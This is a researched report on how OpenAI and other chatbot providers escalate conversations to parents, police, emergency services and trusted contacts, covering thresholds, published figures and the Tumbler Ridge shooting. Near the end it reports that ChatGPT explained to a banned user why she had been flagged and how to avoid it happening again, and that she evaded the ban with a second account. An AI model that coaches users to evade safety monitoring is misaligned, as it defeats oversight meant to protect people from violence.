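# Public reporting on chatbot escalations to parents, emergency services and police

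## How a conversation comes to be reported to someone outside the company

The company that runs a chatbot such as ChatGPT, called the provider, has systems that can inspect what users write. Since 2025, some providers have told third parties about a small number of conversations. They have alerted parents when a teenager seemed to be in danger, and police when a user seemed about to hurt someone.

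The process starts when an automated system flags a conversation or account as possibly dangerous. If the provider then decides, on its own initiative, to tell someone outside the company about the apparent risk, that is an escalation. An escalation to police or another law enforcement body is a referral, and one to the parent or guardian whose account is linked to a teenager's is a parental alert. The threshold is the level of apparent risk at which the provider escalates. A low threshold leads to over-escalation, in which parents and police hear about people who posed or faced no serious danger, while a high one leads to under-escalation, in which no one outside the company hears about some people who did.

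OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, is the best documented provider. It has described its procedure in policy posts, help pages and a letter to a Canadian minister. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Character.AI and xAI have separate policies for their chatbots, so a rule for ChatGPT is not evidence of what happens to a conversation with Claude or Gemini. The documents are also OpenAI's own account of its procedure, and its daily practice may differ.

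### From a flag to a decision

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post of 28 April, gives the fullest account of this process. Automated tools first analyse what users write and how they behave, and any of these tools can raise a flag. They include classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden files.

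Trained reviewers then read the flagged material alongside the surrounding conversation and consider the user's behaviour over time, because an automated system can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it. A novelist's murder scene, for example, may use many of the same words as a real plan. The reviewers may dismiss the case, lower its priority because the risk is low, or send it up for more detailed review. They may also find that the user broke the rules or may carry out an act of violence.

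OpenAI reserves in-depth investigation for a limited subset of cases, those with indicators of potentially serious harm in the real world. Investigators rate the overall risk against what the company calls "structured criteria", and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The post lists none of the criteria, so a reader cannot tell how much weight goes to, say, a named victim, access to a weapon or a history of threats. (OpenAI also uses the word "escalated" for the move to this stage. That is an internal step: still no outsider has heard anything.)

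The process can end in a ban, a message to someone outside the company, both, or neither. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to stop the person from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI does not tell outsiders about most bans, including most of those for violence. A company can therefore ban many accounts for violence while referring very few of the users to police.

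On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced an automatic step that comes before a ban. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when it shows signs that someone is fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If ChatGPT ends several chats for that reason, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. OpenAI said the new safeguards would begin to roll out within weeks but gave no date for this one.

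### Police

OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most*, posted on 26 August 2025, that if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company "may refer it to law enforcement". It was "currently not referring" self-harm cases to police, out of respect for the privacy of people's exchanges with ChatGPT.

Three weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive explained the broader reasoning in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025). He argued that society should protect what people tell an AI as much as it protects what they tell a doctor or a lawyer. He allowed for exceptions. Automated systems would monitor for serious misuse, and the most serious risks might go to human reviewers: threats to someone's life, plans to harm others, or society-wide damage such as a massive cybersecurity incident.

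A letter made public in February 2026 showed how strictly OpenAI had been interpreting "imminent". In it, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, told Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, that OpenAI had not alerted police when it banned the future Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025 because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". She wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so reviewers can now identify a risk of imminent violence even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack in the chat. Under the new protocol, she wrote, the company would refer the same account to police. O'Leary also committed OpenAI to direct points of contact with Canadian police and to periodic reassessment of the thresholds in its automated detection systems, which determine what reviewers see.

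So the same facts fell below the threshold in mid-2025 and above it by early 2026. A rise in referrals between those dates could come from the new rule, with no change in how users behave.

In its April 2026 post, which has the current wording, OpenAI writes that when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", "we notify law ...". The August 2025 wording included "may", which OpenAI has since dropped. It is hard to say whether this limits reviewers' discretion any further, because they must still judge what is "imminent" and "credible", and the flexible criteria require even more judgement. The case for flexibility is that someone planning an attack may never type out the whole plan. But reviewers must then infer the missing parts, and some of those inferences will be wrong.

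OpenAI does not state in the April post what police receive, but a Brazilian case gives some indication. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) cites a news report that OpenAI passed information about a user to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man's lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

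The company does not describe any setting that lets users opt out of referrals, and it does not promise in the April post to tell users when it has made one. Banned users cannot tell from the ban whether the company has also referred them to the police.

### Parents

Parental alerts began on 29 September 2025 with OpenAI's announcement *Introducing parental controls* (2025). A parent and a teenager link their ChatGPT accounts; either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept. If automated systems then detect signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. If the team sees signs of "acute distress", OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and push notification.

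At launch, OpenAI conceded that it might sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger, and judged that better than staying silent. Its policy on police at the time implied less tolerance for false alarms. The difference makes some sense, because a mistaken alert to a parent usually does less harm than a mistaken visit from officers, though perhaps not for a teenager who has reason to fear the parent.

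In July 2026 OpenAI added violence to the reasons it alerts parents. *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) announced alerts for cases in which OpenAI has deactivated a linked teenager's account for breaking its rules on violent threats or acts of violence. An update dated 13 July in *Przedstawiamy kontrolę rodzicielską*, the Polish edition of OpenAI's parental controls announcement, stresses that the alerts are narrow and not intended for fictional writing, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger or abstract questions.

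The two kinds of alert have different triggers. A self-harm alert depends on how much danger reviewers judge the teenager to be in, while a violence alert follows a ban for breaking the rules. As written, the policy would produce no alert about a teenager whose remarks about violence worried reviewers but did not warrant a ban. OpenAI may be about to narrow that gap. According to Bot Mutiny, the company said in October 2026 that it was working on notices to parents when it pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence.

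Parents learn little from an alert, by design. According to OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, they cannot access their teenager's conversations. The early August 2026 version of the page describes a notice with information about what OpenAI detected, any action it took on the account, support resources where they apply, and a way to contact the company. The sample violence alert in Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* contains even less. The parent first sees a notice of an "important update" about the child's account, and tapping "Learn More" opens a message that OpenAI has deactivated the account under its policies on acts of violence. The parent has to ask the child what happened.

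The alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked, but parents can opt out of them. A teenager can stop them by unlinking the accounts, which either side can do at any time, but OpenAI then tells the parent. On its help page, OpenAI describes notice to parents in some detail but does not commit to telling the teenager that an alert has been sent.

Alerts go only to a linked parent or guardian, so no parent receives them if the teenager never accepts an invitation to link accounts. Each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian. The link and the alerts end when OpenAI identifies the account holder as 18 or older. OpenAI offers age verification to users it has moved out of the teenage version too soon, but until someone corrects the mistake, the parent of a 15-year-old wrongly identified as an adult would receive no alerts.

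When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, it said that it planned to add alerts related to eating disorders in the coming weeks, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections*, a story from CNN's news service. The story includes no threshold for these alerts. A threshold would matter a good deal because teenagers talk about dieting and body weight far more often than suicide, which makes it harder to distinguish ordinary conversations from dangerous ones.

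### Emergency services

A provider that believes a user is about to die could also ask for a welfare check, a visit by police or emergency workers to see whether a person is safe. OpenAI has announced that it might do this for minors. It has been much less clear about when it would do so, or whether the arrangement is in force.

Altman made the firmest statement on 16 September 2025. He wrote that if a user under 18 has suicidal thoughts, OpenAI will try to contact the parents and, if it cannot, "will contact the authorities in case of imminent harm". OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), a companion post published the same day, is less firm. It says that if the company cannot reach a parent in a rare emergency, it "may involve law enforcement as a next step". Thirteen days later, when it launched parental alerts, OpenAI said it was still working out the right process and circumstances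 for contacting police or other emergency services. Its example was an imminent threat to life when no parent can be reached, which Altman's statement had already addressed.

OpenAI's April 2026 post mentions law enforcement only in connection with harm to others. For users at risk of self-harm, ChatGPT displays local crisis lines, encourages them to reach out to professionals or people close to them, and in the most serious cases directs them to contact emergency services themselves. The August 2026 help page describes no step beyond alerting a parent in self-harm cases, and it warns that the alerts are no substitute for emergency services. OpenAI has therefore neither withdrawn its September 2025 undertaking nor turned it into a published procedure with a threshold.

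It is unclear what OpenAI would do if a suicidal 15-year-old had no linked parent, since it would have no parent's address or number from the linking process. Altman's wording implies that OpenAI would contact the authorities if the harm was imminent, but the help page's wording implies that nothing would happen outside the chat.

The position is simpler for adults. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to police, which left room for change, but its April 2026 wording is consistent with that exclusion. OpenAI has since offered adults a channel that they have to switch on themselves.

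### A contact whom the user has chosen

One channel for reaching someone outside the company is the trusted contact, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced on 7 May. An adult user names one other adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept. The feature covers personal accounts only, so it doesn't protect someone who confides in ChatGPT through an employer's or university's workspace.

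The May announcement set the threshold at talk of self-harm "in a way that indicates a serious safety concern". By late August, OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* referred to suicide instead. Suicide is the narrower term, since people also injure themselves without wanting to die, but it is unclear whether OpenAI changed its practice or only its wording.

When automated monitoring picks up a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact directly. Human reviewers then read the exchange, and OpenAI notifies the contact only if the reviewers agree that the situation may be serious. OpenAI guarantees that the conversation will not go to human review, and the contact will not be notified, unless the user has seen this warning. In May the company said it tried to complete these reviews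 in under an hour.

The contact receives a short notice with the user's name, the general reason for it, and a request to check in. It includes a caution that the system may have misread how the user feels, but no chat details or transcripts. The user can remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

This channel respects the user's wishes more than any other, but it probably also misses the most people, because it depends on the user naming someone in advance. An isolated person may have no one to name, and someone who is well when they see the setting may not expect to need it.

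### When the authorities ask first

Police can also obtain a user's conversations by requesting them from the company, under different rules from those for referrals, which the company initiates. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), effective from 1 January, requires American authorities to produce a subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent before the company discloses basic account information, and a warrant or equivalent before it discloses what a user wrote.

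In an emergency request, an authority asks for user data without the usual legal process because a life is at risk. The officer has to describe the emergency, explain why there is no time to obtain legal process, specify the records and period needed, and show how the data would help avert the harm. OpenAI decides case by case, and may disclose the data if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the data is necessary to prevent it.

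The rules on notifying the user differ too. When a government demands a user's data, OpenAI promises to tell the user before handing anything over, unless the law forbids it. It may withhold notice in exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency in which telling the user could create danger. The April 2026 post contains no similar promise for cases where OpenAI approaches the police.

Police can obtain the same chat through a company referral or a government request, and a single case may involve both, as when a referral alerts the police and they return with a warrant for the full record. Statistics need to keep the two separate. The number of government requests shows how often authorities came to the company with their own suspicion, but not how often the company's monitoring raised one.

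### What a public report could cover

Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 and an update every six months after that. Rijo points out that the company has not listed the metrics the report will contain, and that its commitment to share "meaningful findings" leaves it to decide what is meaningful.

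One measure is volume: how many conversations the systems flag, how many flagged conversations human reviewers check, and how many end in a ban, a parental alert, a notice to a trusted contact or a referral. These figures mean little unless they are broken down by recipient and country and published with the number of users they cover.

OpenAI cannot work out from its own records alone how many of the people it reported were truly dangerous or in danger, or how many such people it failed to report. A reviewer who sends an alert may never learn what the parent found, and a conversation that no system flagged does not reach a reviewer.

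Finally, the consequences of a report vary. A parent may read an alert at once and find help for the child, or may never open it. A referral may lead to a welfare check, an arrest, medical care or no response. An intervention can also harm someone who was never going to hurt anybody. Families, hospitals and police forces hold most of the information about these outcomes, so a provider that wanted to publish it would first have to ask them for it.

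## Figures that the providers publish

OpenAI has published one official count of its referrals to police. In a post of 30 October 2026, *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, the company wrote that "we made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026" (July to September). It also publishes several much larger numbers that a reader could mistake for referrals, including counts of government requests for user data and reports of child sexual abuse material.

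### Over 200 referrals

OpenAI adds very little to that one sentence. Rijo notes that the company does not name the countries or agencies that received the referrals, separate threats against particular people from broader plots, or say how many arrests or charges followed. Bot Mutiny, working from the post alone, also found no breakdown by outcome or place, no figure for an earlier quarter, and no way for an outsider to check the total. Other outlets have repeated the number, among them TecnoAndroid in *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* (2026), but OpenAI is their only source for it.

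It is also unclear what OpenAI counts as one referral. If it warns both the FBI and a local sheriff about the same person, that could be one referral or two, and sending more material a week later could add another. The 200 referrals could therefore concern fewer than 200 people.

Two hundred referrals in a quarter is a little over two a day. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which cites an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report. That is roughly one referral in the quarter for every 4.5 million weekly users. The rate could be this low because the company refers only the clearest cases or because it misses most of the dangerous ones.

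There is no official figure for any earlier period, so nobody can measure the trend. The nearest substitute is a leaked figure of about 15 to 30 referrals a year, reported by the Wall Street Journal and repeated in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. If the official and leaked figures are both roughly right and count the same thing, referrals have increased enormously, though some of the increase may come from the looser criteria OpenAI adopted in between.

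OpenAI makes one claim about the consequences of its referrals, that they "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and links to two news stories to support it. One is about the Brazilian man whose details reached the Ministry of Justice through the FBI. According to Rijo's summary of the story, the authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet, so his detention began around 20 June. OpenAI must have contacted the FBI before then, which places this referral in the second quarter or earlier and means it is not one of the "over 200". The story is some evidence that a referral can lead to an arrest, but it doesn't show that any referral in the third quarter did. The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty.

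The other story, from the Florida television station WPBF, concerns a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach and makes it harder to tell what the count covers. Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that the 200 referrals concerned "credible and imminent attack planning". The article summarises testimony to a British public inquiry set up after the murder of three girls in July 2024, where Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, was the company's witness. If the description is accurate, the count may leave out referrals for other dangers, such as stalking, in which case OpenAI's full total would be higher. But the article is a weak source, because it dates the Tumbler Ridge attack to January 2026 instead of February and does not quote Fishman on the 200 referrals. A transcript of his evidence would be much more reliable.

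### What OpenAI has promised for 2027

OpenAI's first Community Safety Report will cover July to December 2026, which includes the quarter for which the company has already given a figure. According to Rijo, OpenAI says the report will address "violence prevention and other community safety issues, and the effectiveness of our safeguards". The company plans to explain how it trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to these problems. It also promises anonymised examples of how violence-related harm appears, an account of new safeguards and policy changes, and "relevant data to support these findings".

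The word "effectiveness" is the most promising part of this, but OpenAI could satisfy it in very different ways. It could ask police what they found after each referral and publish the share of cases in which they confirmed a danger, which would be evidence of how accurate the referrals are. It could also publish the share of violent requests that ChatGPT refuses in tests, which would be useful for other purposes but would give no information about referrals.

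The phrase about data gives OpenAI similar discretion. If the company chooses its findings first and then the data to support them, readers may see only the numbers that fit. A table with the same columns every six months would limit that discretion. OpenAI already publishes such a table for government requests.

According to Rijo, OpenAI has not committed to including in its report referrals by country, account bans, the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically, or error rates for age prediction. Age prediction estimates whether a user is under 18, which helps determine whose parents can receive alerts. It is also unclear whether the report will cover self-harm alerts. They might count as "other community safety issues", but OpenAI says its planned examples are of violence.

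OpenAI changed its referral criteria by early 2026 and began sending parents violence alerts in July. A report that starts in July 2026 cannot show how many more referrals the new criteria produced, or how OpenAI handled teenagers' accounts before the new alerts, unless OpenAI adds figures for earlier periods. If it doesn't, readers won't be able to compare two half-years until the second edition, around the middle of 2027. By then ChatGPT may be ending some violent chats automatically, which could change how many cases reach human reviewers.

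### Requests from governments

OpenAI has been counting requests from authorities for longer. Its half-yearly figures separate non-content, content and emergency requests. Non-content requests, such as subpoenas, are for an account holder's name, email address, payment details or transaction history. Content requests, such as search warrants, are for text or files that went into or came out of OpenAI's services. Authorities can therefore use a warrant to obtain ChatGPT's replies, which the Brazilian man's lawyer says were missing from what OpenAI volunteered.

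The table below combines OpenAI's reports for the second halves of 2024 and 2025 with the headline figures for the first half of 2026 from its *Trust & transparency* page. It leaves out the first half of 2025. The numbers in brackets show how many requests led OpenAI to disclose data; the headline figures for 2026 do not include this breakdown.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
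|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Every type of request grew more than tenfold between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, presumably partly because more people were using ChatGPT and partly because more investigators had learned to ask for chat records. The totals do not show how much each cause contributed, or what crimes or emergencies the authorities were investigating.

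In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests, compared with 62 of the 75 content requests. In its report, the company does not explain the difference. Some officers may have asked about an account that did not exist, or failed to supply the details that OpenAI requires. OpenAI may also have doubted that a life was in danger. The figures therefore don't show whether the company is too strict, and ten requests are too few to support much of a conclusion.

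These figures count requests that authorities initiated, so they don't include referrals. But when a referral leads police to return with a warrant, OpenAI records another content request, and the total doesn't separate it from a warrant in a fraud investigation. Some of the rise from 75 content requests to 146 may have started with OpenAI's own referrals, but it is impossible to say how much.

OpenAI received 28 emergency requests from police in the first six months of 2026 and made over 200 referrals to police in the next three months. The periods differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that OpenAI now warns police about apparent danger far more often than police bring an emergency to OpenAI. Yet OpenAI publishes only a rounded total for referrals, while its figures for the second half of 2025 show how many emergency requests it received, how many led to disclosure and how many accounts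 were involved.

The table also excludes secret demands under American national security law, which companies may report only in broad ranges. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 such demands, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. Because the range starts at zero, it does not show whether OpenAI received any.

### Reports of child sexual abuse

OpenAI's transparency page lists 126,597 CyberTipline reports from January to June 2026, the largest number on the page. The CyberTipline is a reporting channel run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit. In its report for the first half of 2025, OpenAI says that it reports child sexual abuse material and child endangerment that it identifies on its platforms. A CyberTipline report may contain the illegal material and information about the user and the victim. NCMEC reviews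 the reports and sends them to law enforcement.

These reports resemble referrals, since the provider starts the process and the information ends up with police. But OpenAI has much less choice about them, because American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find. They also usually involve a different judgement. The reviewer has to decide whether an image is illegal rather than predict what the author of a violent conversation will do, and a company could be much better at one task than the other. The distinction is not absolute, because some CyberTipline reports concern a child whom someone is still abusing, where the danger is as immediate as in any violent threat.

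OpenAI's 126,597 reports cover fewer people than that, possibly far fewer. OpenAI says it may submit several reports about one person, or about one piece of content that appears in different places. The total also includes supplemental reports, which OpenAI sends when it has more information about an especially serious case.

According to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), a summary of an Ars Technica article, OpenAI made 947 reports about 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2024, and 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces in the first half of 2025. Reports grew about 79-fold but pieces of content only about 23-fold, as the average report went from covering more than three pieces to about one. So a good part of the increase in reports seems to come from how OpenAI divided the material between them.

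Readers can notice this only because OpenAI publishes both numbers. It has published only one number for referrals, so if it began sending separate referrals to several agencies where it had previously sent one, the total would rise in the same misleading way and readers would have no second number to check it against.

From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, reports and pieces of content both rose by about 69%, so the way content is grouped into reports seems to have stayed the same. The range of products covered may have changed, because the 2025 figure excludes OpenAI's video app Sora, which came out that September, and the 2026 figure may include it. More users and better detection could also have raised the count even if the abuse was no more common.

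### How many users may be at risk

OpenAI has published estimates of how many users may need help, not of how often the company acts. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week show signs of "potential suicide planning or intent". *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* (Windows Central, 2025) calculated that this is about 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users that Altman had claimed that month. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain such signs, and that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania.

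OpenAI bases the estimate on what people write, so it misses users who hide a plan to die and may count people who are writing a song or worrying about a friend. The total also depends heavily on what OpenAI treats as a sign of such a plan. With 800 million users, a slightly stricter definition that lowered the share from 0.15% to 0.10% would remove 400,000 people from the total without any change in their condition.

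The estimate also covers only a single week. Someone who writes about suicide in March and again in April would be counted in both weeks, so multiplying 1.2 million by 52 would count the same people repeatedly. The share may have changed since the original estimate, because ChatGPT has new models and many new users, and both could have affected what people tell it. If the share had stayed the same, the more than 900 million weekly users of October 2026 would include about 1.35 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent.

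These figures do not show how many escalations took place, since many of these users may have neither a trusted contact nor a linked parent. The 0.15% is a share of all weekly users, so it does not show how many of the 1.2 million were teenagers, or how many of those teenagers had a linked parent. A count of parental alerts would therefore need to be compared with the number of teenagers with a linked parent, and ideally with the number of those who showed signs of acute distress.

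Dividing the 200 referrals by the 1.2 million would be a worse mistake, because the referrals concern danger to other people, while the estimate concerns people who may hurt themselves. The October 2025 figures also cover emotional reliance on ChatGPT, at another 0.15% of weekly users, but do not include an estimate of how many users may be planning violence.

### Percentages that measure something else

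Some of OpenAI's safety percentages measure how often its models behaved as intended in tests, though they can look like evidence about accuracy. In October 2025, OpenAI said that a new version of GPT-5 complied with its desired behaviour in 91% of tests on self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version, according to Windows Central. A year later, it said that newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends.

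These scores measure whether ChatGPT replies to a distressed person in the way that OpenAI wants. They don't measure how well parental alerts work, because those depend on flags and human review. ChatGPT could give a perfect reply to a suicidal teenager whose conversation no tool flagged. The tests also used automated evaluation or simulated conversations, so the replies that real users receive may be better or worse than the scores suggest. The two pairs of figures appear to come from different tests, so the step from 91% to 99% is not a measured improvement.

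OpenAI's published figure that comes closest to measuring the accuracy of its flags is for images. On 16 November 2026 it announced a classifier for child sexual abuse material, developed with NCMEC. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in early tests with partner organisations, the classifier flagged 48% fewer images while detecting the same number of abusive ones, and that an image it flagged was twice as likely to be abusive.

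The arithmetic is consistent. If the older method flagged 100 images and the new classifier flags 52, with the same number of abusive images in each group, each flag is about 1.9 times as likely to be right. The positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, has therefore almost doubled.

The announcement does not give the share of flagged images that were abusive. If 10 of the original 100 flagged images were abusive, the positive predictive value rose from 10% to about 19%, and most flags are still wrong. If 50 were abusive, it rose from 50% to about 96%. The result also does not show the classifier's sensitivity, which is the share of all abusive images that it catches, because both methods might have missed the same large number.

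Measuring the same thing for referrals would be much harder. A trained person can usually tell whether an image was flagged correctly by looking at it. If police visit a man who has written about shooting his colleagues and he never shoots anybody, the visit may have stopped him, or he may never have meant it. OpenAI could still publish simpler facts, such as how often police told it that they had found a weapon or considered the threat credible, but it has made no specific promise to do so.

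### What is missing, and the other companies

OpenAI's transparency page has no figures for referrals, parental alerts, trusted-contact notices, welfare checks or false alarms. Some of these should be easy to produce. The company presumably records each parental alert it sends, for example. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, Torney and Radesky welcomed its safety commitments but wrote that "we need evidence that they work" (*What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, published by the child-advocacy organisation Common Sense Media). A count of alerts would be only a small part of that evidence.

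Two other OpenAI publications could also cause confusion. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI says it has "disrupted and reported over 40 networks" since February 2024. "Reported" refers to its public threat reports, and the networks include scams, cyber operations and covert influence campaigns. The count does not measure how many people OpenAI referred to police. OpenAI publishes its *Transparency Report 2025* under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The report covers ChatGPT, its search function, the catalogue of custom versions called GPTs, and a forum for developers. The table below does not use the report's figures.

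Google publishes totals for its reports to NCMEC but, according to Briefly, not what share of them relates to AI. A report about a file in someone's online storage would count toward the same total as one about a conversation with Gemini. Google's totals cover a much wider range of services than OpenAI's figure but are even less useful for understanding chatbots.

In the table, "promised" means that OpenAI has announced a publication but has not released it. "Not checked" means that a company may or may not publish such figures, so those entries are not a basis for ranking OpenAI against its competitors.

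| Provider and type of contact | Volume | Accuracy | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: referrals | Published: over 200 in July–September 2026. Promised: "relevant data" for July–December 2026 | Promised: "effectiveness of our safeguards", with no measure named | Published: links to two news stories. Promised: anonymised examples of violence-related harm, not necessarily of what referrals led to |
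| OpenAI: parental alerts, trusted-contact notices and welfare checks | None on its transparency page | None on its transparency page | None on its transparency page |
| OpenAI: bans and appeals | None on its transparency page; EU report not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Google | Published: reports to NCMEC, without a separate figure for AI. Referrals and alerts not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
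| Anthropic | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Meta | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Microsoft | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Character.AI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| xAI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

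## Cases made public by journalists, governments and courts

Most of what outsiders know about individual cases comes from leaks, police files and lawsuits. These sources include details that the providers' totals lack, such as what a user wrote, who read it and what the police did next. But they cover only about ten people, who were not chosen as a representative sample.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

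In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She had written about gun violence over several days, according to Mint, and employees who read the messages thought she might act on them and wanted to alert the police. According to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities*, OpenAI considered a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but decided the case did not meet its threshold. It banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

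On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home and then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the shooting. The Wall Street Journal made the June ban public about ten days after the attack.

After the RCMP named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account to get around the ban, which its system for spotting returning users had missed. O'Leary disclosed this in her 26 February letter to the Canadian government, in which she also wrote that OpenAI's newer criteria would have led to a referral.

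It is unclear when those newer criteria took effect. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to help refine them "several months ago". According to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, a reporter asked for the exact date of the changes and got no answer. If OpenAI loosened its criteria before the attack, the banned account would have met the new standard, and a review of old cases could have led to a referral in time. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, seems to have understood that the changes came after the attack. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026), he said OpenAI had told his government that police would have heard about the account had the changes been in place before the killings. But O'Leary was writing 16 days after the attack, so "several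 months ago" suggests that at least some of the work came before it.

In early March, Solomon, the minister who had received O'Leary's letter, asked Altman to have OpenAI go back over every message it had flagged in the past year and reassess whether to refer it to the RCMP, Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Solomon said Altman had told him that reassessments were already under way. OpenAI would not comment and does not appear to have published any results since. The only public evidence that the review began is Solomon's account of what Altman told him, and there is none that OpenAI finished it or reported anyone because of it.

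The result would be unusually informative because reviewers would have judged the same conversations under the old criteria and then the new ones, so any extra referrals would be due to the criteria alone. The quarterly total of over 200 can't isolate that effect.

In April, Altman apologised to the town, writing that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police to the account it banned in June (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

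### What the lawsuits have brought out

By November 2026, victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the local school district had filed 41 lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman over the shooting. The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account in 2025 found the threat credible and recommended contacting Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The claim is consistent with the Wall Street Journal's account of an internal disagreement, but no court has yet tested the claim.

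OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the cases, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police. Its lawyers also described the chat history. Van Rootselaar sent about 30 messages a day on average between January and October 2025 and about three a day from November, they said, and none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. (The first account closed in June, so these figures presumably include the second.)

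If the lawyers are right, the reviewers in June 2025 cannot have read a plan to attack that school, which supports OpenAI's explanation of why the case fell below its old threshold. The absence of such a plan would matter less under the newer criteria, which do not require the user to have discussed a target. It also would not show how alarming the other messages were.

For most of 2026, only OpenAI and the police could judge that. In September, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quoted Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, as saying that the company had refused to give the chat history to the provincial government. That same week, Mark Follman of the American magazine Mother Jones published the first detailed account of both sets of conversations. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about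 OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), Follman reported that Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT about the ban, and that the chatbot explained why OpenAI had flagged her and how she could avoid it happening again.

Follman also asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, but the company declined to answer his questions. If no system flagged the account, the automated tools failed, and looser referral criteria would not have helped because no reviewer would have seen the messages. If a system did flag it, either nobody reviewed it in time or someone looked at a second set of violent messages and again decided against a referral. These failures need different remedies, and probably only OpenAI knows which one occurred.

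On 3 December, Jacqueline Scott Corley, the federal judge in California hearing the cases, refused OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs sealed, so more of the record will soon become public. According to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and an American law on stored communications. Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it. She allowed only narrow redactions, such as removing advice on making weapons.

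The plaintiffs' unredacted complaints were due on the public docket on 8 December, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). The complete logs will take longer, because the two sides have a week to discuss redactions and another two weeks to file a joint motion about them. The logs will contain only what Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT wrote to each other, so the plaintiffs would need internal messages or testimony to find out how the reviewers argued for a referral and why OpenAI's leaders turned them down.

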